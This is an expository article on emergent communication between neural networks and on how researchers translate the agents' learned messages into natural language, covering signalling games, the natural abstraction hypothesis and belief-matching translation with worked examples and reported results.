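# Translating the messages of trained agents into natural language

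## Signalling games and the question of shared categories

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning in which researchers give two or more neural networks a task that requires them to exchange messages, whose meanings develop during training. The messages carry no information at first, but usually do after many thousands of rounds. Nobody designed the protocol (the learned mapping from what one network observes to messages, and from messages to what the other network does), so no dictionary exists for it. Translating it means finding human words for what each message conveys. This has a practical use, because people may need to check the messages such networks exchange or communicate with the networks themselves. It also bears on the older question of whether a learner that had never encountered human words would sort things into the categories people use.

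### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic signalling game in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning among parties with no prior language in which to agree on it. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends one of a fixed set of signals. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and picks an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players want the receiver to take it.

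Suppose there are two states, rain and sun, and two signals, a red flag and a white one. Using red for rain and white for sun works perfectly, and so does the reverse. Lewis called an arrangement a signalling system if each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right action. With n states and n signals there are n! signalling systems (24 for four states), all equally good, and the players only have to settle on the same one. They can also settle on something worse. If the sender always waves the red flag, the receiver can do no better than act on the usual weather, and then neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. With three or more states there are partial versions, in which the players use separate signals for some states and the same signal for others.

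A sender with fewer signals than states has to use at least one signal for several states. The states that share a signal form a category in the sense used here.

### The referential game

Much of the work on translation uses a descendant of Lewis's game, the referential game, in which the receiver must pick the sender's target out of a set of candidates using only the message. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built an early version with photographs. One round runs like this:

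1. The program draws two concepts at random from a list of 463 (cat, apple, car and so on) and one photograph of each. One photograph becomes the target. The other is the distractor, a candidate that is not the target.
2. The sender receives both photographs and knows which is the target.
3. The sender transmits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or, in other runs, 100.
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one.
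5. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

Training is trial and error. The sender's network gives every symbol a probability and draws one accordingly, so the early rounds are guesswork. Lazaridou and colleagues used a standard rule called Reinforce, which in its simplest form changes the sender's weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(m | x)

where R is the reward, x is what the sender observed, m is the symbol it happened to send, and π(m | x) is the probability it had given to that symbol. A win makes the same symbol likelier the next time something similar comes up. After a loss R is 0 and the weights stay put. The receiver's choice of picture follows the same rule. Nothing in the formula concerns what m ought to mean, and no example of human usage enters the training. After 50,000 training rounds the pairs picked the right photograph in 99 or 100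 per cent of test games, under every network design and vocabulary size that the researchers tried.

In a later version of the signalling game, described in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of agents that took turns sending and receiving, with 100 symbols and, in the harder settings, ten photographs per round. The receiver learns from more than the reward. After a failed round it is told which picture was the target, and it also practises sending the symbol that the sender used. Populations of ten agents reached about 97 per cent success on photographs of faces and of everyday scenes, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

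### Symbols and vectors

A message can be a discrete symbol or a vector, which is a list of real numbers that one network computes and the other takes in. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a vector passes between two networks much as activity passes between two layers of one network. During training, the error signal can therefore flow back from receiver to sender and indicate how each number should have differed. In effect, the two agents become a single large network. A discrete symbol blocks the error signal, so each agent learns from the reward alone and, like two people talking, has no access to the other's internal states.

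The difference is just as large for a translator. With 100 symbols, the translator can collect every photograph for which an agent sent symbol 17 and look at them. Vector messages, which researchers often call neuralese, seldom repeat exactly, so they can't be grouped this way. The translator has to either decide which vectors count as the same message or compare a vector with an English phrase by what a receiver would believe on getting each.

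Discrete messages are still far from readable. Lazaridou and Baroni's survey of systems that send strings of symbols includes one whose message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which 5261 was associated with food, 2250 with baked food and 5211 with pizzas. This example is unusually clear, and they warn that an analyst generally does not know where one "word" stops and the next starts, or whether a symbol is used the same way in different contexts.

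### What a pretrained image network supplies

Agents in these games rarely start from raw pixels. Lazaridou and colleagues first ran each photograph through VGG, a vision network that other researchers had trained to sort pictures into 1,000 named classes. The agents received either VGG's 1,000 final class scores or the 4,096 numbers from the layer before. Only the agents' own small networks learned from scratch.

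So the agents start without language, but their vision is already trained. An agent that receives class scores gets a photograph of a dog as a list of how strongly the picture resembles each of 1,000 things that people have named. If it then uses one symbol for dogs and cats, much of the sorting was done before the game began. The 4,096-number layer is one step further from the labels, but the same labels shaped it. Toquebiau and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without category labels. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because people took the photographs and chose subjects they have words for.

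### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One reason to expect that an undesigned protocol can be translated is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that many different learners in the same world converge on largely the same categories, including those that humans use. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, only a small summary of the details matters to anything far away. For a box of gas, that summary is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, because collisions erase the details of the molecules' positions. The second is that these summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will find approximately the same ones. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly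 empirical, and wrote in 2021 that the tools to test it did not yet exist.

Signalling games seem like a natural way to test the hypothesis that other learners arrive at human categories. The reward depends only on whether the receiver finds the target, so a sender that still develops one symbol for dogs and another for vehicles has reached human categories without human words to guide it. If the sender instead wins every game with groupings that cut across all human concepts, that is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for similar learners and tasks.

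Agreement would be hard to interpret, though. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, compares shared concepts to the body shape shared by sharks and dolphins. It argues that similar learners with similar data and pressures will end up alike, and that their likeness need not show that the category lies in the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the systems themselves. Both explanations fit rather well for agents whose visual input is processed by VGG.

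Wentworth and Lorell (2025) treat the hypothesis mathematically in *Natural Latents*. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, that two models can make identical predictions but have entirely different internal structures. They ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of whatever concept another agent uses. Suppose two agents agree in their predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and each agent's concept accounts for all the dependence between the two (the "mediation" condition). Then the first agent can be sure exactly when its concept can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone ("redundancy"). A concept that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the molecular details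 of one chunk carry no information about those of another.

### Four objects and two symbols

A toy game shows how much room this leaves. The world holds four objects and the sender has two symbols, which it applies to the target without regard to the distractor. Here are three protocols, and a relabelled copy of the first:

| Object | Protocol A | A, labels swapped | Protocol B | Protocol C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
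| red circle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| red square | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| blue circle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue square | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Protocol A sorts by colour and B by shape, while C pairs the red circle with the blue square. The distractor is chosen at random from the other three objects. In every protocol, two of those three have a different symbol from the target, so the receiver can identify the target. The third has the same symbol, so the receiver has to guess. The success rate is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 for all three protocols. Assigning one symbol to three objects and the other to one would give only 3/4, so training pushes the agents towards pairs, but not towards any particular pairing.

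Protocol A and its swapped copy differ only in their labels, so a two-entry dictionary translates one into the other, as with the red and white flags. This mildest kind of difference is easy to mistake for a difference in categories. Toquebiau and colleagues measure how often two agents send the same symbol for the same scene. When they trained populations to 95 per cent success on the face photographs, the figure was 74 per cent where agents took turns at both roles, and 16 per cent where half only sent and half only received. But two agents using A and its swapped copy would score zero on this measure while sharing every category, so a low score does not show whether the categories differ.

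Protocols A and B group the objects differently. Even with the best dictionary for translating between them, they agree on only two of the four objects. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C, so the three groupings are equally far apart.

Yet a translator would report success with A ("red", "blue") and B ("circle", "square") but have trouble with C, because English has no single word for "red circle or blue square". How easy a category is to express depends on the listener's vocabulary. Suppose a language had words for circle and square and a word "glim" for C's first group, but none for colours. Its speakers would have to render "red" as "glim circle or non-glim square". In real protocols the awkward cases are milder. Using human annotations of the faces, Toquebiau and colleagues found that one symbol tended to go with faces marked as smiling, young and blond, among other attributes.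 An English speaker can recognise that combination without having a noun for it.

The toy game also shows why a successful translation needs to be compared with chance. Four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways, two of which follow a single attribute, so a sender that chose a split at random would have a two-in-three chance of producing messages that translate into one word each. With a third attribute, size, there are eight objects and 35 even splits, only three of which follow a single attribute. A one-word translation there would be fairly good evidence that something favours human-like categories.

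Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not distinguish between A, B and C. If each picture is cut down the middle, either half shows both the colour and the outline, and so which of the four objects it is. The full four-way distinction is therefore a natural latent over the two halves. Colour alone is not, because the two halves of a red object also share a shape, and shape alone and C's grouping fail in the same way. Ruling out C requires the further claim that learners draw on a roughly discrete set of abstractions. For example, a learner could in principle track a weighted sum of a gear's speed and its temperature, but the claim is that learners don't. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, lists this claim separately, and the evidence it collects from neural networks is mixed. Separately trained networks often have similar features, but in one set of experiments,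 networks with the same design and the same order of training data still learned different representations.

All this assumed that the sender ignores the distractor, which it doesn't have to do in the photograph game. It can rank the four objects in any fixed order and use symbol 1 when the target ranks above the distractor and symbol 2 when it ranks below. Two symbols are then enough to win every round, but neither stands for a fixed set of objects, since the red square gets symbol 1 against one distractor and symbol 2 against another. Something like this must have happened in the experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues. In their first set of games, the simpler of their two sender designs used only two symbols and won 99 per cent of the time. Two fixed categories cannot achieve that with hundreds of concepts, because target and distractor would fall into the same category at least about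 half the time, which caps success near 75 per cent. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that comparing the average brightness of a patch in the two pictures would be enough, and no noun would translate a symbol used that way.

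## What counts as a translation of an agent's message

Claiming that no noun translates a symbol requires a standard for what counts as translating it. For French and English, the standard comes from bilingual people and texts in both languages, but a protocol that two networks developed between themselves has neither. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) addresses this problem for agents that exchange vectors of 64 numbers. It considers three criteria for a good translation, which often lead to the same phrase but can lead to opposite phrases for the same message.

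### The three criteria

Here, m is the agent's message, h is a human phrase that might translate it, x is what the sender observed, y is the receiver's own view of the situation, and a is the receiver's action.

Under the co-occurrence criterion, the best translation is the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends m:

choose the h with the highest p(h | m)

Standard machine translation counts which phrases occur together in paired sentences. For agents, researchers can run the sender through situations that people have already described and count which description occurs most often with each message. But as Andreas and colleagues point out, the description and the message may still serve different purposes, because a person and an agent in the same situation may choose to mention different things.

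Under the semantic criterion, the best translation is the phrase that gives the receiver the same belief about what the sender observed. By Bayes' rule, a receiver who gets m should give each possible x a probability proportional to p(m | x), the rate at which the sender uses m for x, times the probability that x had beforehand, given y. The KL divergence then measures how badly the belief from the phrase stands in for the belief from the message:

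KL = Σ p(x | m, y) × log [ p(x | m, y) / p(x | h, y) ]

where the sum runs over everything the sender might have observed. The result is zero when the two beliefs are the same, and infinite if the phrase rules out something that the message leaves possible. A phrase that is merely vaguer than the message costs much less. Since the receiver's view changes from round to round, the score of a translation is an average over situations.

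Under the pragmatic criterion, the best translation of a message m is the phrase h that makes the receiver act most like it would after receiving m, whatever the receiver comes to believe. That is, p(a | h, y) should be as close as possible to p(a | m, y).

### The hexagon and the lever

Andreas and colleagues use a small example to separate the semantic and pragmatic criteria. The example has three shapes and two languages. One language has a name for every shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The sender learns which shape is the target, and the receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size.

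Suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a small pentagon and a large hexagon, all equally likely. Speakers of the first language can win every round. Speakers of the second win at most two rounds in three, because "many" leaves the receiver guessing between a small shape and a large one. Now someone has to translate "hexagon" into the second language:

| Word the receiver hears | Belief in triangle | Belief in pentagon | Belief in hexagon | KL divergence from "hexagon" | Lever |
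|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hexagon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | large |
| many | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | either, half the time each |
| few | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | large |

The divergences are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Under the semantic criterion, the translation is "many", which is true but doesn't rule out one wrong shape. Under the pragmatic criterion, it is "few", which is false but always leads to the right lever.

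The divergence is infinite because the speakers never make mistakes. If they used the wrong word once in a hundred times, the divergence would be about 4.6 nats for "few" and 0.70 for "many", and the choice would be the same.

The pragmatic translation also depends on facts that have nothing to do with how the agent uses its words. If the triangle were small instead of large, "few" would lead the receiver to the wrong lever, so the pragmatic translation of "hexagon" would become "many", even though the sender's language hadn't changed. In the original version, "triangle" and "hexagon" both translate as "few" because both call for the same lever. This would mislead anyone who wants to know which categories the sender has.

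### Common phrases that convey little

If people always chose correctly between "few" and "many", co-occurrence would also yield "many" for "hexagon". But people are often vaguer than they could be. Suppose they say "a shape" 60 per cent of the time, whatever the target, and choose correctly between "few" and "many" the rest of the time. Then p("a shape" | hexagon) is 0.6 and p("many" | hexagon) is 0.4, so co-occurrence yields "a shape". A receiver who hears this learns nothing, and the divergence is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. The divergence for "many" is still 0.69, because the word narrows the target to two shapes, and it would be the same even if people said "many" only once in a hundred times.

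Translating by co-occurrence can also fail with informative phrases if people and agents have different strategies. Andreas and colleagues mention a game in which the receiver must pick out a colour, which some speakers describe by hue and others by lightness. If most people name the hue and the agent signals lightness, the phrase that most often accompanies a message for a pale blue target may well be "blue". Under the semantic criterion, the translation can still be "light" or "pale", as long as some people use those words.

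They also compared the criteria in a driving game, where two cars that cannot see each other have to cross without colliding. A listener was given a translated message and two possible situations, and had to guess which one the speaker had been in. When people's messages were translated for an agent, the agent guessed correctly 45 per cent of the time with translation by co-occurrence, 61 per cent with translation by matching beliefs, and 50 per cent with phrases picked at random. Translation by co-occurrence therefore gave the agent no useful information about the situation, and matching beliefs still led to many wrong guesses.

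### Exact translations and the best available one

A translation is exact under the semantic criterion if the divergence is zero in every situation where the message could occur. "Few" translates "triangle" exactly, but "many" is only the best available translation of "hexagon". The distinction matters because a translator that chooses from a fixed list of phrases (the candidate inventory) always has a best one to return, even if it is poor. In the other direction, "many" has no acceptable one-word translation, because "pentagon" and "hexagon" each rule out a shape that "many" leaves open, which makes both divergences infinite.

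The score alone doesn't show how good the best available translation is. In the earlier game of four objects, symbol 1 of protocol C stood for the red circle and the blue square. The words "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" each exclude one of the two, so they all score infinity. If the inventory also holds the word "thing", which fits all four objects, that word has the lowest score, log 2. This is the same 0.69 nats that "many" scored for "hexagon". Saying nothing would score 1.10 for "hexagon", so "many" conveys part of that message. But saying nothing would also score 0.69 for symbol 1, so "thing" conveys none of its message. A translator should therefore report how much better its phrase scores than saying nothing.

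Checking a translation only in the situation that produced it is also not enough, because descriptions with different meanings can pick out the same objects there. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) studies a game in which the sender sees a scene of up to 20 objects and must convey which of them belong to a chosen set. If the only red objects in the scene are also the only circles, "the red ones" and "the circles" describe the same set. Andreas and Klein therefore held each message fixed, gave the receiver other scenes, and compared its choices with the objects that a person's description of the original set would pick out in those scenes.

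The receiver's choices agreed with the human description on 92 per cent of individual objects, where random guessing would give 50. They agreed on every object in 63 per cent of scenes, but only 35 per cent of the message pairs agreed in every scene tried. By this test, about a third of the human descriptions were exact translations, and most of the others were decent approximations. The figure for objects alone would make the translations look much better than this. Even an exact match shows only that the message and the description were used in the same way, and Quine's point that rival translations can fit the same behaviour still applies.

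In some protocols, a message may have little consistent meaning for an exact phrase to capture. A protocol is semantically inconsistent if the things a message stands for need not resemble one another. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove, under mild assumptions, that such a protocol can be optimal when the receiver has to pick the target out of a set of candidates, but not when it has to reconstruct what the sender observed.

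### Whose belief counts

The semantic criterion concerns the receiver's belief, but the calculation uses only the sender's behavior and the prior probabilities, not the receiving network. Andreas and colleagues concede that neither people nor agents generally compute such a belief explicitly, but they rely on earlier findings that a Bayesian model can describe both.

This matters when the receiver ignores the message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message correlates with what its sender observes or intends to do, from positive listening, in which a message changes what its receiver does. The two need not occur together. If the sender reports faithfully but the receiver ignores it, a semantic translation still recovers the report, while the pragmatic criterion cannot distinguish between messages because they all lead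 to the same behaviour.

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) define a signal's informational content as the probabilities of the various states of the world given the signal. These probabilities would be the same even if the receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act. A signal's functional content is the states that help keep it in use because the receiver benefits from its response in those states. They give the example of vervet monkeys, which run for the trees when they hear a certain call. Even if most calls are false alarms, the functional content is "snake", because the monkeys benefit from responding when there is a snake. The informational content might be only that a snake is somewhat more likely than usual. Like the pragmatic criterion, functional content depends on what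 the receiver does, but it picks out a state of the world rather than an action.

The translator and its reader can also be trained together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with the vectors inside a language model. One network describes a vector in English, and a second rebuilds the vector from the description. A description scores well if the rebuilt vector is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this score compares vectors, not claims, so it cannot establish that the description is true.

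In the hexagon example, the first network could write "few" for the hexagon's vector, and the second could learn to rebuild the vector from that word. The score would be perfect even though the description is false. Andreas and colleagues avoid this by taking the meaning of each phrase from how people use it, so the translator cannot give a word a meaning of its own. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, move closer to the semantic criterion by scoring a description on the whole range of vectors compatible with it. In their tests this curbed the growth of made-up content, although a trained network still reads the descriptions.

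### Understanding or working together

Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic criterion because they wanted people to understand the agents, including the abstractions the agents use. A person who hears "few" pulls the right lever and believes that the target was a triangle. After a hundred such translations, she might conclude that the sender has a single category for triangles and hexagons, when it has a name for each.

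The pragmatic criterion is more attractive when a person and an agent only need to get something done. A driver approaching a blind crossing needs to know whether to brake, but doesn't need an accurate estimate of the other car's coordinates. The criterion also concerns actions, which can be observed, unlike beliefs. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) count this difference against models in which speakers aim only to inform their listeners. Andreas and colleagues accept that a pragmatic translator would be the natural choice if cooperation were the only goal, but they also prove a limit on how much reward the semantic approach can lose.

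How much a false but useful message harms the receiver depends on what the receiver does next. Sumers and colleagues simulated a game in which the receiver chooses one of three objects, each worth the sum of hidden values for its colour and shape. The sender may make one statement, true or false, about one of these values, such as "circles are worth 2". A sender that aimed only to give the receiver accurate beliefs earned it 0.539 points on average. A sender that aimed to get the receiver to choose the best object told the truth 33 per cent of the time and earned it 1.18. But when the receiver relied on those same statements across all possible sets of three objects, its average fell to 0.486, slightly below its average with the truthful sender.

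Sumers and colleagues then had senders choose their statements with all nine objects in view. A sender that always picked the statement that would lead the receiver to the most valuable choices now told the truth every time, and the receiver earned 1.28 points across the sets of three. These are simulations with a receiver that takes everything literally, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond. But the result has a general explanation, which is that the more kinds of decision a receiver faces, the fewer false beliefs are harmless. Two phrases that led to the same choice in every conceivable decision would have to produce the same belief. In the hexagon game, adding one lever for the number of sides would make "few" a bad translation on pragmatic grounds too.

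An ordinary referential game lacks this variety because the receiver only decides which candidate to pick. When Sumers and colleagues simulated one, senders that aimed to influence beliefs behaved identically to senders that aimed to influence actions. A translation that helps people win this kind of game therefore passes a pragmatic test, but it may not convey what the message means in other settings.

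The same choice arises when researchers train the agents. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, reward agents for task success and, separately, for how closely the receiver's belief matches the sender's, again measured by KL divergence. They illustrate the purpose of the second reward with the word "blue", which people understand in both "avoid the blue box" and "find a blue cup". Training for task success alone does not reward agents for developing words that carry over between tasks, so their messages may be tied to one task before anyone tries to translate them.

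## Translating by matching the receiver's beliefs

Andreas and colleagues built a working translator based on the semantic criterion. It learns from two sets of examples, one of agents sending each other messages and one of people describing the same kinds of situation. Agents don't have to play with people, and nobody has to pair messages with phrases by hand. The game connects the two languages because agents and people use them to talk about the same things.

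### Scoring a phrase

With the same symbols as before (m for the agent's message, h for a human phrase, x for what the sender observed and y for the receiver's own view), Bayes' rule gives the receiver this belief:

β(m, y) = p(x | m, y) = p(m | x) p(x, y) / Σ p(m | x′) p(x′, y)

Here p(m | x) is how often the agent sends m when it observes x, p(x, y) is how often the views x and y occur together in the game, and the sum runs over every observation x′ the sender might have made. The same formula gives the belief from a phrase if p(m | x) is replaced with p(h | x), the rate at which people say h when they observe x.

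The score of a phrase is the average KL divergence between the two beliefs:

q(m, h) = Σ p(x, y | m, h) × KL( β(m, y) ‖ β(h, y) )

The translator returns the phrase with the lowest q. An invented colour game shows how a phrase can match the message in one situation and fail in another. The table gives the rates at which an agent sends a certain message and people say two words, depending on the target:

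| Target | Agent sends m | People say "light" | People say "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pale blue | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| dark blue | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| pale yellow | 90% | 30% | 1% |

Half of the rounds pair pale blue with dark blue and half pair it with pale yellow. Either colour in a pair is equally likely to be the target. When the alternative is dark blue, the message makes the receiver 90 per cent sure of pale blue. "Light" makes it 86 per cent sure, a divergence of 0.01 nats, and "blue" leaves it at 50 per cent, a divergence of 0.37. When the alternative is pale yellow, the message and "light" both leave the receiver undecided, so the divergence for "light" is 0. "Blue" makes it 98 per cent sure of pale blue, a divergence of 1.28. Over all rounds, q is 0.003 for "light" and 0.81 for "blue". Co-occurrence would instead choose "blue", because people say it in 34 per cent of the rounds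 where the agent sends m and say "light" in only 29 per cent.

### Estimating the score

In a real game there are too many possible observations to sum over, so Andreas and colleagues estimate q by sampling:

1. Draw a situation from the game, consisting of what the sender observes and what the receiver sees.
2. Draw other observations that the sender could have made, given the same view for the receiver.
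3. Compute the divergence over this short list instead of over every possible observation.
4. Repeat for many situations and average the results.
5. Do this for every phrase in the candidate inventory and return the phrase with the lowest average.

Translation in the other direction, from a person's phrase to an agent's vector, works the same way with the roles exchanged.

The procedure needs p(m | x) and p(h | x), and Andreas and colleagues estimate each with a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The agents have a memory, so their messages depend on earlier steps as well as the current observation, but the first network learns to imitate the messages from the current observation alone. Message vectors seldom repeat exactly, but two observations can produce overlapping ranges of vectors because Andreas and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to every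 message during training. A vector in the overlap could have come from either observation.

The second network learns from human examples to predict how likely people are to use each phrase in the inventory. It treats each phrase as a single unit, so two phrases that share a word are no more related than any other two.

One approximation moves the method some way back towards co-occurrence. The logarithm in the KL divergence has two parts. One compares p(m | x) with p(h | x), and the other compares how common the phrase and the message are overall. Andreas and colleagues treat all phrases as equally common, which makes the second part a constant that they can ignore. But the second part penalises phrases that people use for nearly everything. Without it, the scores in the colour game would be 1.08 for "light" and 1.41 for "blue", so "light" would still win, but by much less. If every round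 paired pale blue with dark blue, "blue" would win, with 0.37 against 1.06. Andreas and colleagues mention that a learned estimate of how common each message is could replace the constant. Belief matching still did better than co-occurrence in nearly all their tests, so the approximation cannot have removed the whole difference between the two methods.

### How much reward a translation can cost

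The score takes no account of the receiver's actions, so a translation with a low q might in principle still lead to bad ones. Proposition 1 limits the damage. It concerns a simple game with one message and one action, in which the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the receiver is rational, meaning that it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its belief. If every translation has a q of at most D, then

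expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward without translation − √(2D)

The proof uses the total variation distance δ between two beliefs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

1. Pinsker's inequality states that the KL divergence is at least 2δ². Since the average divergence is at most D, the average δ is at most √(D/2).
2. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of any fixed action changes by at most δ when one belief replaces the other.
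3. Let a be the best action under the message's belief and a′ the best action under the phrase's belief. Evaluating a under the phrase's belief instead of the message's lowers its expected reward by at most δ. Switching from a to a′ loses nothing there, because a′ is the best action under that belief. Evaluating a′ under the message's belief again costs at most another δ.
4. The total loss is at most 2δ in each situation, and on average at most 2√(D/2), which equals √(2D).

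The square root makes this guarantee loose. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the range of rewards. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound is at least 1 and rules out no possible loss. For example, translating the hexagon of the previous section as "many" gives a divergence of 0.69 and a bound of 1.18. The actual loss is 0.5, because the receiver pulls the right lever half the time instead of always.

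The score also doesn't quite match the proof, which needs an average over the situations in which the agent is likely to send m. Andreas and colleagues describe q that way, but p(x, y | m, h) also depends on the phrase h, so a situation gets little weight if people would seldom say h in it. Suppose a game pairs animals only with animals and vehicles only with vehicles, and the agent uses one message for cats and cars. Nobody says "cat" in a vehicle round, so these rounds get no weight, and "cat" can score a perfect 0 as a translation even though a person who hears it in a vehicle round still has to guess.

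This problem affects translations as well as the theorem. A message that covers both cats and cars clearly cuts across human categories, but the formula as written could hide this by giving "cat" an excellent score. Averaging over all situations in which the agent sends m, whatever people would say in them, fixes the problem and makes the proof work.

### When only some people talk like the agent

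People often play the same game with different strategies. They may name colours by hue or by lightness, and drivers may report absolute or relative positions. Proposition 2 covers the case where each strategy has its own phrases and exactly one strategy matches the agent's. If that strategy's phrases translate the agent's messages with a q of 0 and all other phrases have a q above 0, the translator picks only phrases from the matching strategy, however few people follow it.

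The result follows directly from choosing the lowest q. Andreas and colleagues note that strategies can share phrases as long as they never use the same phrase for the same observation. The translator then recovers a mixture of strategies whose weights depend on the situation.

If some people divide up the world as the agent does, the proposition guarantees that a perfect translator will find their words. If nobody does, the guarantee doesn't apply, but the translator still returns the best phrase it has. The practical version of the method is also less likely to capture rare strategies, because its inventory contains only phrases that people use fairly often, and a network that has seen a phrase a handful of times can only roughly estimate when people use it.

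### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tried the method on two referential games and the driving game. Only the driving game uses messages that people sent while playing. The human messages for the referential games come from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions.

In the colour game, the players see two colours, and the agents receive each colour as three coordinates. The inventory contains all words that occur at least five times in the colour data. In the bird game, the players see two photographs, and a pretrained image network first turns each photograph into 256 numbers. The inventory contains the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in the descriptions.

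For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues paid pairs of online workers to steer two cars through thick fog on an 8-by-8 grid. The workers could send messages of one to three words. They played 382 games, 282 for training and 100 for testing. The inventory holds every message that occurs more than three times.

The main test measures beliefs with the guessing task already described for driving, in which the listener chooses between two possible situations. When the message goes from an agent to a person, a simulated person does the listening. This is a simple regression model, fitted to the human examples, that scores how well a phrase fits a situation and ignores word order. The last column of the table gives the same listener's accuracy with a speaker of its own language:

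| Game | Direction | Random choice | Co-occurrence | Belief matching | No translation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours | person to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds | agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds | person to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving | agent to simulated person | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
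| Driving | person to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching does best in every row, but its advantage varies a lot. The advantage is largest when an agent's messages about colours or birds are translated for a simulated person, who then does about as well as with human descriptions. When people's descriptions are translated for agents, the agents do much worse than they do with each other. Part of the reason must be that people's phrases contain less information even before translation. If a person says "blue" and both candidates are blue, no translation can identify the target.

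The score of 0.86 for colours is higher than the 0.83 that the simulated listener reaches with human speakers. Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agents had found a better way of describing colours than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. They could well be right, since the agents communicate almost perfectly with each other. But the translator and the simulated listener learned from the same human examples, so the translator may favour words that this listener handles well.

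How far the scores apply to real people depends on how good the simulation is. Andreas and colleagues report that it matched real people's judgments 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for both birds and driving. These figures are the same as the simulated listener's accuracy with human speakers in the table, so "matched" probably means that the model picked the situation a person had described. If so, the check shows that the simulation interprets ordinary human messages fairly well, but not that real people would understand the translated ones.

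Driving was the hardest game. Even two agents with a shared protocol reached only 0.85, because messages sent mid-drive often contain little information about the driver's location.

A second test measured cooperation. Andreas and colleagues replayed the recorded moves and messages of a human driver and let an agent drive the other car, with the human's messages translated for it. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.35 with random messages. Two agents that shared a protocol earned 1.93. Belief matching improved on random messages by about a third as much as a shared protocol did, and co-occurrence by about a quarter as much.

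With 100 test games, the difference between 1.54 and 1.49 may well be due to chance, and both methods completed 67 per cent of games. The comparison with 1.93 is also somewhat unfair to both methods, because the recorded driver never reacts to the agent, while two agents can adapt to each other. Proposition 1 does not apply directly, since the game has many steps and rewards above 1.

### What a fixed list of phrases can reveal

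Andreas and colleagues infer from the translations in the bird game that the agents seem to tell birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. This inference is plausible, and it is the closest the experiments come to a finding about the agents' categories, but the translator could choose only among the 50 most common two-word phrases in people's descriptions of birds. If most of these phrases name a size or a colour, as seems likely, the translator would have produced phrases about size and colour even for agents that relied on the texture of the background. The belief score of 0.75 is better evidence than the phrases, because translations unrelated to what the agents convey would have scored near 0.50.

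The method cannot build new phrases either. Given "small" and "yellow", it can't produce "small but not yellow" unless people used that phrase often enough to put it on the list. It also treats each of the agents' vectors as a whole and does not look for separate parts that convey size and colour. Andreas and colleagues name both problems as tasks for later work. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) avoids the fixed list by using machine translation without paired examples to turn agents' messages into whole sentences.

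Belief matching is hard to combine with free composition because the score depends on how often people would say each candidate phrase in each situation. Researchers can estimate this for 50 phrases from a few thousand examples, but for most ten-word sentences they have no examples.

### Vectors exchanged between language models

Andreas and colleagues suggested in 2017 that their approach could extend well beyond games, since one network encoding an input for another to decode is a kind of communication game. This suggestion has become more relevant with systems of several language models, some of which exchange internal vectors instead of text. This is meant to lose less information. Unlike protocols developed from nothing, these vectors come from models already trained on English, but a reader still has to interpret lists of numbers.

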